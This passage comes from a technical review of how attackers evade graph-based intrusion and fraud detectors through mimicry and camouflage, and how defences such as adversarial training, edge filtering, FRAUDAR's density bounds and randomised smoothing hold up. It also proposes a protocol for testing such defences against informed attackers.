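StreamSpot discards the most detail. It replaces names with types, so the file that stores a computer's passwords and a holiday photo both become "file". It then gives each fragment of the graph a list of +1s and −1s, adds up the lists position by position, and keeps only the sign of each total. Suppose 600 fragments of normal activity have +1 in some position and 400 have −1, for a total of +200. An intrusion with 50 fragments, all of them −1 in that position, lowers the total to +150. The sign stays positive, so the intrusion doesn't change that part of the summary.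 StreamSpot can detect the intrusion only in positions where the total was already close to zero.

Unicorn's counts retain more information, but an intrusion's share of them depends on how busy the computer is. An intrusion that accounts for 40 fragments makes up 10% of the counts when there are 400 fragments in total, but only 1% when there are 4,000, even though the harmful path is the same.

Goyal and colleagues evaded all five detectors on every one of more than 100 attack graphs by adding activity that resembled normal work, without changing the steps of the attack. The approach also worked against several detectors at once, and they adapted it to live attacks. They attribute the failure to a design choice shared by all five detectors, which give up the history in the full graph to make their models fast and widely applicable.

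They also tried a general-purpose attack program that learns by trial and error. After seven days, it hadn't succeeded once against StreamSpot, the simplest of the detectors. Anyone who had tested StreamSpot only with that program would have concluded that the detector was robust.

The attacker in this study could take any number of actions within the processes it controlled. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker with enough time to take many extra actions. Each added action also leaves another record that a different kind of monitor could examine.

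### Detectors that judge single nodes

Besides mimicry, another reason to move away from whole-graph summaries was that small intrusions barely change them. In an attack that *THREATRACE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses as an example, fewer than 1% of the graph's nodes were related to the intrusion, so a summary of the whole graph hardly differed from normal. Their detector, ThreaTrace, scores each node separately. A GNN predicts each node's type, such as process or file, from its surroundings, and the detector flags the node if the prediction is wrong or too uncertain. One malicious process in the example had thousands of connections to outside addresses, which made it look unlike any ordinary process.

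Node-level detectors held up well against the 2023 attack. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested it on seven recent detectors, including the node-level designs ThreaTrace, Flash, Magic and NodLink. Most were largely unaffected, apparently because camouflage meant to change the summary of a whole graph does little to change the surroundings of one node.

In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2026), Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban attacked ThreaTrace, Flash, Magic and NodLink with a method designed to evade node-level detection. It adds activity that suits the particular malicious node, rather than activity that is common on the computer. Recall fell by 59% on average, and to zero in the worst case. The number of false positives hardly changed, so an analyst watching the alerts would have had little reason to suspect anything. The method reduced recall over 35% more than earlier methods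 did, while adding about a seventh as many edges.

Resistance to the 2023 attack was weak evidence that these detectors were robust, because the attack's camouflage was aimed at a different kind of detector. They did much worse against camouflage designed to evade them.

Missing context again explains why the evasion works. ThreaTrace and Flash check whether a node behaves like its type, and there are only a few types. Yang and colleagues point out that a compromised process may still behave like a process, so the detector predicts its type correctly and gives it a low anomaly score. The detector doesn't check whether the process behaves like the particular program it is supposed to be.

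Two features of the study limit how well the 59% applies to a real network. The attacker largely knows how the detector works and can check in advance whether the camouflage succeeds, perhaps on a copy trained with public data. The study also measures recall by nodes rather than intrusions. An analyst may need only one flagged node to discover an intrusion, so a detector that misses most malicious nodes could still expose the attack.

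### Tying behaviour to a name

Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, describe a detector that uses names as well as types. It groups processes by program name, files by file name and connections by port number. For each group *c*, it learns the centre $\mu_c$ of normal behaviour and a radius $R_c$ that takes in 98% of normal examples. A node with name *c* and behaviour *z* raises an alert if

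$$\|z - \mu_c\| > R_c \quad \text{or} \quad \arg\min_k \|z - \mu_k\| \neq c$$

Suppose the radius for the web server nginx is 1.2. A process named nginx is 0.9 from the centre for nginx but only 0.5 from the centre for find, a program that searches for files. Its behaviour is within the normal range for nginx but resembles find more closely, so the detector raises an alert and gives the analyst this reason.

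This stage produces many false alerts. On CADETS, a dataset from DARPA's 2018 exercise, it flagged 19 malicious nodes and 1,941 ordinary ones. Some programs, such as mv (which moves files) and sleep (which waits), make nearly the same system calls, so the detector confuses them. ProvAgent passes these alerts to a team of AI agents, which investigate them and look for related activity.

To test resistance to mimicry, Yan and colleagues ran the published code for the 2023 attack on the CADETS data and found that detection stayed stable. They argue that borrowed activity often doesn't fit the program's name and so makes the mismatch larger. That makes sense for an attack that ignores names, but they didn't test an attacker who knew that ProvAgent checks them. Such an attacker would have fewer kinds of activity to choose from, which might make evasion harder without preventing it.

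Names also provide less protection when the program is a general-purpose tool. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of intrusion detection research, that intruders often use legitimate tools such as PowerShell, and that the resulting graphs closely resemble those of ordinary administration.

### Combining several views

Yang and colleagues' detector, ProvFusion, scores each node in three ways. The first score measures how unusual the node's name and other attributes are. The second is based on its position in the graph, without using names, and the third measures how plausible its interactions are. ProvFusion converts each score to a percentile of normal activity and applies seven rules that combine the percentiles differently. It raises an alert for a node if at least four rules flag it.

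Across six DARPA datasets, ProvFusion found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes with 6.2 false alerts, and detected 13 of 14 attacks. One node in the attack it missed had percentiles of 0.40 for attributes, 0.99 for position and 0.39 for interactions. Only its position was unusual, so the vote did not flag it. Requiring agreement between views keeps false alerts rare, but strong evidence from one view may not be enough to flag a node.

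Yang and colleagues replayed the 2023 attack with different amounts of camouflage. The first row of the table comes from their ordinary test on CADETS, which has 68 malicious nodes:

| Added edges | Malicious nodes found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

The paper reports that the attack hid none of the malicious nodes that ProvFusion had found, but its figures show that ProvFusion found two fewer during the attack. The attack had a larger effect on false alerts, which increased because the added edges looked unusual. This may help the defender, since some of those alerts could lead an analyst to the intrusion.

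Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 attack was designed to evade another kind of detector and isn't a suitable test of theirs. They say the next challenge is to design adaptive attacks on detectors like ProvFusion.

### Training on altered graphs

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed *MirGuard* to reduce the effect of added activity. During training, it creates altered versions of each graph by adding or removing nodes and edges and by swapping the features of nodes of the same type. It makes only changes that would make sense on a computer. For instance, a process may write to a file, but a file can't connect directly to the network. The model learns to give two versions of the same graph similar summaries and different graphs distinct ones.

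The tests used five kinds of manipulation, three applied to the data under examination and two to the training data. Each changed a preset share of the graph: 10%, 20% or 50%. The table shows F1 when the manipulation added links between malicious and ordinary nodes:

| Detector | No manipulation | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirGuard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Flash | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Magic | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
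| ThreaTrace | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

MirGuard tolerates these changes better than the other detectors. But Sang and colleagues based the manipulations on earlier studies and didn't tailor any of them to MirGuard. MirGuard had also been trained on the same general kinds of changes. A 50% change is a severe test of tolerance, though Sang and colleagues note that an intruder could hardly make one unnoticed. A small change chosen with knowledge of MirGuard might do more harm, as such changes did to the node-level detectors.

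MirGuard's high F1 scores don't show that it is a better detector than ProvFusion, whose F1 on CADETS was 0.52, because the studies used different versions of that dataset. Sang and colleagues count 12,846 abnormal nodes in theirs, while Yang and colleagues count 68. The choice of labels and test data can change a result completely. For example, ThreaTrace flagged 0.2% of the ordinary CADETS nodes in the MirGuard study and 94% in the ProvAgent study.

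### Following events to their root cause

Goyal, Wang and Bates argue in *R-CAID* (2024) that standard methods of summarising graphs can't connect events to their root causes, which leaves detectors vulnerable. R-CAID therefore builds root causes into the summary, restoring the context that early summaries discarded.

In the Firefox example, anything that the process "clean" does can be traced back to the malicious server. If it opens a hundred ordinary files, its surroundings look more normal, but its origin stays the same. Root causes are therefore probably harder to disguise than a node's surroundings. But a root cause is less informative when it leads to both harmful and harmless activity, as a browser often does.

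The four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked do not include any of these newer designs. In published tests, ProvAgent, ProvFusion and MirGuard resisted older or preset camouflage, but it is still unknown how well they would resist an attack designed for them.

### True records and false records

When an intruder imitates normal activity, the audit log remains accurate. The intruder's program did open the files and make the connections recorded there, just as a launderer's rerouted payment does reach another account. A better detector could still find the intrusion in the same records. If the intruder deletes or forges records, the evidence may no longer be there for any detector to find.

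Heinzl and Nissl make this distinction explicit. They treat mimicry as control over behaviour and list four kinds of control over the evidence:

| What the attacker can do | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|
| Change the dates stored with a file | A separate audit record of the change |
| Delete or delay individual records | Logging that makes later alterations detectable, for records already stored |
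| Control one computer or its logger | The same kind of logging for earlier records, and records from other computers |
| Control every source of records | Nothing in the records themselves |

Studies of mimicry sometimes mix imitating normal activity with altering the audit data directly. Yan and colleagues describe tampering with raw audit data as a form of mimicry, although ProvAgent assumes that no one can alter the logs. One manipulation in the MirGuard tests swaps features between nodes in the training data, which an intruder generally couldn't do just by running different programs.

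Most designers assume accurate records and don't test their detectors on inaccurate ones. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on provenance-based detectors. In 28 of them, the designers either trust the records or treat tampering as out of scope. None of the designers in the 38 papers says which conclusions would hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Nasr and colleagues also assume intact records, so their 59% figure measures what an intruder can achieve without tampering.

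Root-cause analysis depends especially on complete records. If the record of Firefox writing the file "clean" is missing, the process appears to have no origin. A detector could treat a missing origin as suspicious, but this would cause false alerts because uncompromised systems also lose records when they are overloaded.

Timestamps can fill some gaps, but only if the clocks are accurate enough. If one computer's clock is accurate to within 2 seconds and another's to within 3, the order of two events, one on each computer, is certain only when their timestamps are more than 5 seconds apart. In a 2007 study that Heinzl and Nissl cite, only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers had clocks within 10 seconds of the correct time. An intruder who moves quickly between computers may therefore leave records that don't show which step came first.

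Forged timestamps can be consistent with each other, so a consistency check doesn't prove that they are real. Exposing a forged log requires a record that the intruder can't reach, such as one on another computer. Similarly, a tanker's copied track can pass a consistency check, and exposing it requires a satellite image that the crew can't edit.

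## Training and filtering defences, tested against attackers who know them

Outside evidence can expose false records, but most launderers and fraudsters leave true records, so catching them depends on the detector itself. Researchers have mainly tried to make detectors harder to fool by training them on graphs that an attack has altered, or by making them ignore edges that look planted. Both methods have looked good in published tests, but most of those tests used attacks designed for a different detector.

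### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G,\Delta)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}),\, y\big)$$

The maximum is the evasion attack on a fixed detector. The minimum is over θ, so training looks for the detector whose worst case is least bad. Nobody can solve this exactly on a large graph, so training alternates between a short attack and a small correction. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, repeat these steps:

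1. Attack the current detector on the training graph, using 20 gradient steps.
2. Adjust θ once to reduce the detector's errors on the altered graph.
3. Attack the validation data in the same way, and save this version of the detector if its error there is the lowest so far.
4. Discard the altered graphs and start again from the clean ones.

The first ten rounds of training omit the attacks. Training ends after 3,000 rounds, or sooner if 200 rounds pass without improvement. An ordinary round needs one gradient calculation and the two attacks add 40, so each round that includes them takes roughly forty times as much computing.

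Memory used to be the bigger obstacle. An earlier method that stored a number for every pair of nodes would need several terabytes for the citation graph of 169,000 papers. Gosch and colleagues used a variant of PR-BCD that needed less than 20 gigabytes and took about ten seconds per round, so even 3,000 rounds would take little more than eight hours.

### The detector learns from the attack it meets

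The limits on the training attack affect what the detector learns. On one citation network, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while the average paper has fewer than six edges, so an attack limited only in total can rewire a paper's whole neighbourhood. The edges then carry no reliable information, and the detector's best response is to ignore them. On a small social network, a model trained against such an attack gave the edges almost no weight. Such a model is very robust to changes in the graph, but a bank could get the same result with a detector that uses no graph.

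Gosch and colleagues therefore added a limit for each node, usually half its number of edges. A model trained against this attack kept using the graph.

In *AN-GCN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training suits images better than graphs, because a change to an image is too large once people can see it, and graphs have no similar limit. Their model classifies nodes without reading any edges, so changing the edges cannot fool it, and it reached an accuracy of 82.7%. This works when a node's own features carry most of the information. A money mule stands out mainly through the payments in and out of the account, so a detector that ignored those connections would make the mule harder to catch.

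### Passing the test from memory

Gosch and colleagues also found a mistake in how earlier studies had tested adversarial training. The test nodes were already in the training graph, and only the attack changed the graph afterwards. A defence could therefore appear perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and scoring that copy instead of the attacked one. A bank that did this with last month's payments would miss every new crime.

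Instead of storing the graph itself, the models used a similar shortcut called self-training. One model predicts the labels of the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on those predictions. Because the predictions came from the clean graph and covered the test nodes, the second model could memorise the answers. Gosch and colleagues found that, in the old setting, one of their models had an accuracy of 82.0% on a clean citation network and 81.4% after an attack with a budget as large as the number of edges. In 2019, *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* had credited adversarial training with robustness that came mostly from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

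A second round of the same tests used nodes that the model had never seen. The table shows accuracy on a citation network before and after an attack with a 25% budget and a limit for each node. The flexible GNN learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance.

| Training | Graph convolutional network | Flexible GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% → 45.3% | 74.2% → 50.8% |
| With self-training | 73.1% → 54.5% | 73.7% → 63.7% |
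| With self-training and adversarial training | 71.8% → 56.2% | 73.7% → 70.1% |

The best model lost less than four points to attackers who had full knowledge of it. But adversarial training accounts for only part of the gain. It raised the flexible GNN's accuracy under attack by 6.4 points, about half as much as self-training did. It raised the plainer model's by 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. On two other citation networks, the flexible GNN gained about 2 and 9 points. A bank that trained its existing GNN this way might therefore gain little unless it also changed the design.

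### Adversarial training for anomaly detectors

These results come from citation networks, where nobody is trying to avoid detection, so they may not carry over to crime. Adversarial training did restore part of the performance that Heijmans and colleagues' payment detectors had lost, and two other studies have tried it on anomaly detection.

*Improving Robustness of GNN-based Anomaly Detection by Graph Adversarial Training* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defends against poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data. One network alters features and edges to cause as many errors as possible. A second network learns to separate its representations of clean nodes from those of altered ones, and to rebuild a cleaner graph. On four datasets of banned users and fraudsters, the attack lowered the defended detector's ROC-AUC by 0.05 to 0.15, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 for the best of the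 seven other detectors.

This advantage is modest, and the test favoured the defence because the only attacks were random changes and changes made by the generator it had trained against. An attacker who studied the finished detector might find changes that the generator never made. ROC-AUC can also be high despite many false alarms when anomalies are rare, and in one of these datasets they make up only 2.6% of users.

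*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trained intrusion detectors on mild changes to the graph and tested them on much larger ones, including up to 1,000 added nodes. The hardened detectors consistently caught more attacks than the originals, though none caught every attack. Adding nodes had little effect on either kind of detector until the attacker added more than 100. The comparison uses the detection rate, which would also rise if a detector flagged more traffic of every kind, including benign traffic.

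### Removing edges that look planted

Training takes a lot of computation, so many defences clean the graph instead of changing how the model is trained. Jaccard-GCN deletes an edge if its two nodes have too few features in common. It scores each pair by dividing the number of features both nodes have by the number at least one has. Two nodes with ten features each and two in common score 2/18, or 0.11, and lose their edge if the threshold is higher. GNNGuard uses a different measure of similarity and filters edges each time the GNN combines neighbours, rather than once at the start. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with an approximation that keeps broad patterns, such as large communities, and drops the fine detail, where the effects of one well-known attack appear.

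Robust aggregation keeps the edges and changes how the GNN combines neighbours, for example by using something close to a median instead of an average. A median limits the effect of a few extreme neighbours, but it can fail suddenly. In the earlier example, a fake review with a suspicion of 0.8 had neighbours at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the fraudster added bland reviews at 0.1. The alert threshold was 0.6:

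| Bland reviews added | Score with an average | Score with a median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.500 |

The median resists one bland review better than the average does, but three are enough to evade it, while evading the average takes four. One of the original neighbours already looked honest, so adding three makes honest-looking neighbours the majority, and the median then falls among them.

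Filters have a further problem in fraud detection because they rely on genuine edges joining similar nodes. Criminals deal with honest people all the time, as victims, customers and suppliers, and an edge between two very different parties may be the best evidence of fraud. Suppose a mule's account has a suspicion score of 0.2 based on its own features, three ordinary neighbours at 0.1, and two shell companies at 0.95 that send it money. Averaging the account's own score with the mean of its neighbours' scores gives 0.32. A filter that removes any neighbour whose score differs by more than 0.5 deletes both shell companies and lowers the result to 0.15, which hides the mule even though nobody has attacked the system.

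A bank could avoid this by sending the odd edges to an investigator instead of deleting them. The filter would then be a second detector, and the bank would have to deal with its false alarms.

### Seven defences, each with its own attack

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested how well such defences hold up against an attacker who knows how they work. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. The seven included Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. They did not test adversarial training.

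Each defence faced an attack designed with knowledge of the data, the model and the defence itself. Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, because the attack only had to consider pairs of nodes similar enough to pass the filter. SVD-GCN took three days, because its approximation makes gradients unstable. The attack replaced the approximation with a simpler formula during the search, then tested the resulting edges on the real defence. Links to nodes that already had many neighbours worked especially well. Deleting edges was unusually damaging to GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, and filtering can't restore deleted edges.

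When a defence makes yes-or-no decisions, an attacker usually needs a workaround, such as switching the filter off to get useful gradients and back on for the final test. In the fraud gang experiments, CARE-GNN resisted attacks better when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN than when it was a plain network. An attacker who took the filter out of the surrogate might remove that advantage.

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness by how far accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores the graph, over a range of attack budgets. For attacks on single nodes, they used the share of targets that the model still classified correctly. The new attacks lowered these measures by an average of 40% compared with attacks designed for an undefended network. SVD-GCN's accuracy on one citation network fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. Almost half of the defences were less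 robust than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others were about equally robust. Soft-Median-GDC and a defence based on random changes during training kept some of their advantage in some settings.

The researchers had also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy, so poor settings don't explain the result. But they tested them on two small citation networks and let the attacker change any edge. A launderer has far fewer options, and a weak filter might stop some of them.

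*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that most defences look for one property that separates planted edges from original ones, so an attacker can avoid edges with that property. It also describes an alternative, which is to train a detector on edges from attack algorithms so that it recognises anything unlike the original graph. This detector doesn't need a hand-picked property, but it still depends on which attacks supplied the training examples.

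### How EDoG passed its test

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *EDoG* that their defence withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it. EDoG scores every edge by the likelihood that an attacker added it. It combines three methods, including one that predicts which nodes should be linked, given the rest of the graph. Another learns to rebuild small pieces of the graph edge by edge, and treats as suspicious any edges it would not have added. This method uses small pieces because an attack usually touches few of them. With a single planted edge, more than 99% of the pieces were clean.

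Both methods fail when an attacker adds many edges to one node. A single link from a group of biologists to a physicist looks odd, but several such links look like a normal pattern. EDoG's remaining method looks for such attacks by flagging nodes whose neighbours belong to an unusual mixture of classes. It too assumes that honest nodes have fairly uniform neighbourhoods, which is often untrue of bank customers.

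EDoG's ROC-AUC was between 0.73 and 0.86 against four kinds of attack, averaged over two citation networks and a graph of one company's transaction rules. Even at 0.86, about 750 genuine edges in a graph with 5,400 edges would look more suspicious than a typical planted one.

In the adaptive test, the attacker ran EDoG on the clean graph and then used only edges from the least suspicious 25%. This restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half in most cases, and Xu and colleagues conclude that EDoG is difficult to bypass.

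This test was much weaker than the attacks on the other seven defences. It gave an existing attack fewer edges to choose from, so a lower success rate was to be expected. The attacker never searched for edges that would both fool the classifier and keep EDoG's scores low. It also didn't recalculate those scores, which change once the new edges are in the graph. A better attack might add several edges that make each other look normal. Xu and colleagues identify this as a weakness of two of the three methods. The 25% limit was also stricter than necessary if a defender has time to inspect only the most suspicious few percent.

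SVD-GCN's designers also tested it against an attack adapted to their defence, but that attack did much less damage than the one Mujkanovic and colleagues later built. EDoG may be more robust than SVD-GCN, but its own test can't establish that, because only a mathematical guarantee can rule out a better attack.

### When a worse detector looks more robust

A good attack can still give a misleading result if the measurement is poor. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested three detectors that treat computers as nodes and their communications as edges. They used records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a DARPA exercise, and a company whose traffic they combined with simulated intrusions. An attack counted as successful only if the detector missed both the harmful event and the events added to cover it. The table shows the share of attack events that succeeded with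 0, 2 and 10 added edges:

| Detector | Los Alamos | DARPA | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGRNN | 12% → 68% → 100% | 0% → 0% → 28% | 3% → 4% → 4% |
| EULER | 13% → 100% → 100% | 3% → 38% → 100% | 3% → 0% → 0% |
| ARGUS | 18% → 100% → 100% | 2% → 20% → 98% | 4% → 3% → 3% |

Adding two edges hid every attack event in the Los Alamos data from EULER and ARGUS, but adding ten edges to the company's data hid almost nothing from any of the three detectors.

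The detectors were no better on the company's data, where they flagged between 6.5% and 26% of normal traffic. In one simulated intrusion, ARGUS caught 528 attack events and flagged 1,529,202 normal ones, or 2,896 false alarms for each attack event caught. The detectors also flagged the added edges that would have hidden an attack best, and the edges they did not flag hid little. Lower accuracy can make a detector look more robust, as Wang and colleagues point out, and in the extreme case a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade.

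Mujkanovic and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the models that were most accurate on clean data were also the most robust. Their measure counted all errors, so a model couldn't score well by putting every node in one class. Evasion success rate, by contrast, doesn't count mistakes on honest traffic.

Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate prevents one from looking robust only because it flags more honest payments. Suppose detector A flags 1% of honest payments, and an attack cuts its recall from 90% to 60%. Detector B flags 20% of honest payments, and the same attack cuts its recall from 95% to 93%. B looks more robust, but if the bank raises B's threshold so that it flags only 1% of honest payments, its recall might be 40% even before an attack.

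The choice of threshold can also favour one detector over another. PIKACHU, another detector in the study, sets its threshold using the test data's labels, which no real defender has. Wang and colleagues did not attack PIKACHU, partly because its scores have no usable gradients. It remains untested and might fail against an attack planned on a surrogate model.

### A test for the next defence

These failures suggest a short protocol for testing any detector or defence:

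1. Set the threshold on unaltered data, at a false-alarm rate that the organisation can afford to investigate, and keep it there.
2. Let the attacker change only what a real evader controls, with a limit for each account as well as a total.
3. Make the same number of permitted changes at random, many times, and record the best result.
4. Give the attacker the complete detector, including any filter, and enough time to design an attack for it.
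5. Reject any plan that no longer achieves the attacker's goal, and count how many targets escape under the rest.

As an easier first test, a defender can run a new defence on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published from their attacks. A defence that fails on any of them needs no further testing, but passing proves little. SVD-GCN would have passed part of this test if the collection had not included the graphs designed against it.

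Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these conditions:

| Evaluation | Realistic limits | Informed attacker | Random comparison | Fixed false-alarm rate | Goal still achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heijmans and colleagues, payments | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Not checked |
| Choi and colleagues, fraud gangs | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, network intrusion | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
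| Xaviar and Ardakanian, sensors | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Not checked |

None of the four meets all five conditions. Reifschneider's test of disguised attack boats comes close. The attacker knows the alarm limits, those limits stay fixed, the share of harmless boats that trigger an alarm is known, and the attacking boat still reaches its target. But the detector uses no graph, and the test compares the evasive course with a straight approach instead of random ones.

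None of the four studies in the table uses a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the easiest condition to add. The researchers already have a score for every node or payment, so they could choose the threshold that flags 1% of the honest ones and report recall there before and after the attack. Checking that the attacker still achieves the goal takes more work. For payments, the attack search would have to reject any rerouting that leaves an account unable to pay or sends the money to the wrong recipient.

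## Provable limits on what an evader can hide

A few defences come with proofs that cover even attacks nobody has tried. One kind of proof sets an upper bound on how much fraud a group can commit without being detected. The other, a robustness certificate, guarantees that no change up to a stated size can alter a decision.

### How FRAUDAR scores a group

FRAUDAR, the dense-group detector from 2016, works on graphs with accounts on one side and targets, such as products or followed users, on the other. It scores a group *S* of accounts and targets by total suspiciousness divided by size:

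$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} c_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is any separate evidence against node *i* (zero if there is none), and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from account *i* to target *j*. Without the division, the whole graph would always be the most suspicious group. Dividing by the number of possible links instead would not work, because one account linked to one target would get a perfect score.

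Hooi and colleagues set each link's weight to 1/ln(*d* + 5), where *d* is the target's total number of links. A link to someone with 12 followers counts as 0.35, and a link to someone with a million counts as 0.07. Without this weighting, the densest groups would mostly be celebrities and their fans.

Checking every possible group would take too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and removes the node that contributes least to the group's score. It repeats this until no nodes are left, then returns the highest-scoring group it found along the way. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links.

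### Why links to honest targets don't help

Suppose 100 fake accounts sell followers to 50 customers. Each account follows six customers, which makes 600 links, and each customer has 12 followers, all of them fake. The group's score is 600 × 0.353 / 150, or 1.41. Each account then follows 1,000 celebrities as camouflage:

1. The 100,000 new links all lead to targets outside the group, so the group still contains 600 links.
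2. The group still has 150 members.
3. The weight of a link depends only on how many followers its target has. The celebrities gained followers but the customers did not, so each of the 600 links still counts 0.353.

The score is still 1.41. If the weight depended on how many links the account has, the group's score would drop from 1.67 to 0.58, because each account would go from 6 links to 1,006.

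Hooi and colleagues tested this by planting a block of 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews. Once the block had 4% of its possible links, about eight per account, FRAUDAR's F1 was at least 0.95 with every kind of camouflage they tried. Camouflage aimed at popular products made sparse blocks easier to find, because the search picked up the fake accounts together with those products.

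### The limit on hidden fraud

The greedy search can miss the densest group, but it always finds one at least half as dense. Call the densest group *S*\* and its score *g*\*, and suppose no node has separate evidence against it. A node's contribution to a group is the total weight of its links inside that group.

1. Every member of *S*\* contributes at least *g*\*. If one contributed less, removing it would raise the average, and *S*\* would not be the densest group.
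2. Consider the moment just before the search removes its first member of *S*\*. The remaining set still contains all of *S*\*, so that member still contributes at least *g*\*.
3. The search always removes the smallest contributor, so every other node in the remaining set also contributes at least *g*\*.
4. Adding up all the contributions counts each link twice. The total suspiciousness of the set is therefore at least half its size times *g*\*, and its score is at least *g*\*/2.
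5. The search returns the best set it passed through, which scores at least as high as this one.

So if the search finds a score of 1.5, no group in the graph can score above 3. A ring of 100 accounts and 50 customers has 150 members, so its total suspiciousness can be at most 450. If each link counts as one, the ring can hide at most 450 of its 5,000 possible links (9%), an average of nine fake followers per customer.

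With the logarithmic weights, the limit also depends on what share of a customer's links is fake. Hooi and colleagues assume that this share is at least λ, since a customer who bought only a few links would hardly benefit. A ring of *m* accounts and *n* customers can then hide at most

$$2(m+n)\; g_{\text{found}}\; \ln\left(\frac{m}{\lambda} + 5\right)$$

links. Suppose the group that scored 1.5 consists of targets with 2,000 links each. With weights, its score is 1.5/ln(2,005), or about 0.2. If the search finds nothing denser and at least half of each customer's links are fake, the ring can hide 315 links instead of 450. If the fake share can be as low as 5%, the limit is back at 450, because the customers may then be as popular as the honest targets.

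The limit can be strict on real data. In a graph of 90,000 TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues report that 50 fake accounts reviewing 100 to 1,000 products would have to create fewer than 2% of the possible links to avoid detection. Their formula gives a looser limit for small rings. The search never returns a score below that of the whole graph, so the limit for 100 products is at least 2.6%. But even at 5%, each product would get only 2.5 fake reviews on average.

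### Thin fraud, hijacked accounts and honest crowds

The limit grows with the size of the ring, so fraudsters can hide more by spreading the same work over more accounts. With 1,000 accounts instead of 100, the ring with 50 customers can hide 3,150 links, which is 63 per customer but only about three per account. Vendors charged $0.26 for a phone-verified US account, so the extra 900 accounts would cost about $234.

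The proof still holds for hijacked accounts, because their owners' honest links are camouflage that already exists. FRAUDAR found planted rings of hijacked accounts about as well as it found other planted rings. But a seller with many hijacked accounts may evade the search by using each one only once or twice. If the search does find them, a platform that closes the whole group also punishes the owners.

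The proof also doesn't guarantee that the search returns the fraudulent group. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* shows that the result must include a fraudulent node if the densest fraudulent group scores more than twice as high as the densest honest one. If the densest honest group is a fan club that scores 1.5, the search could in the worst case miss every member of a fraud ring that scores 2.9. If the ring scores above 3, the search is guaranteed to return at least one of its members, but not the rest.

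Density is not proof of fraud either. When the researchers checked samples from the large block in the Twitter graph by hand, they classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. Some crimes also don't require density. A chain of payments has one fewer link than it has accounts, so with unweighted links its score stays below 1 however much money it moves.

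### Voting over damaged copies

FRAUDAR's proof applies only to its own score, but randomised smoothing can give guarantees for almost any detector. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the detector on each and takes the majority verdict. *EvA* (2025) explains that the majority changes slowly as the input changes, whichever detector is used, so the defender can bound the worst case.

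The simplest version deletes each edge with probability *p*. Suppose an evader adds *r* edges. In a share $p^r$ of the copies, the deletions remove all of them, and those copies are statistically the same as copies of the original graph. Assume the worst about the rest, that every one of them votes for the evader. If the original verdict had a share $v_1$ of the votes and its closest rival $v_2$, the original verdict now has at least $p^r v_1$ and the rival at most $p^r v_2 + (1 - p^r)$. The verdict therefore cannot change if

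$$p^r\,(v_1 - v_2 + 1) > 1$$

With two possible verdicts and 95% of the votes for "fraud", the formula gives these limits:

| Chance of deleting each edge | Edges left for an account with 20 | Added edges that cannot change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 63 |

A larger guarantee requires hiding more of the graph from the detector. At 99%, most copies leave this account with no edges, so the detector must rely on the account's own features.

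The guarantee applies even when the verdict is wrong, so a launderer whom the detector already misses can be certified as honest. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose verdict is both correct and guaranteed. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier smoothed GNN with a certified accuracy of 60% against the deletion of any ten edges in the graph.

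A bank also has to contend with seeing the graph only after the evader has changed it. It could work backwards from that graph, using a certificate that covers both added and deleted edges. If no set of ten or fewer edge changes would turn an "honest" verdict into "fraud", then ten or fewer camouflage edges cannot be the reason for that verdict. Investigators could concentrate on the "honest" verdicts without this guarantee.

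### Guarantees against new accounts

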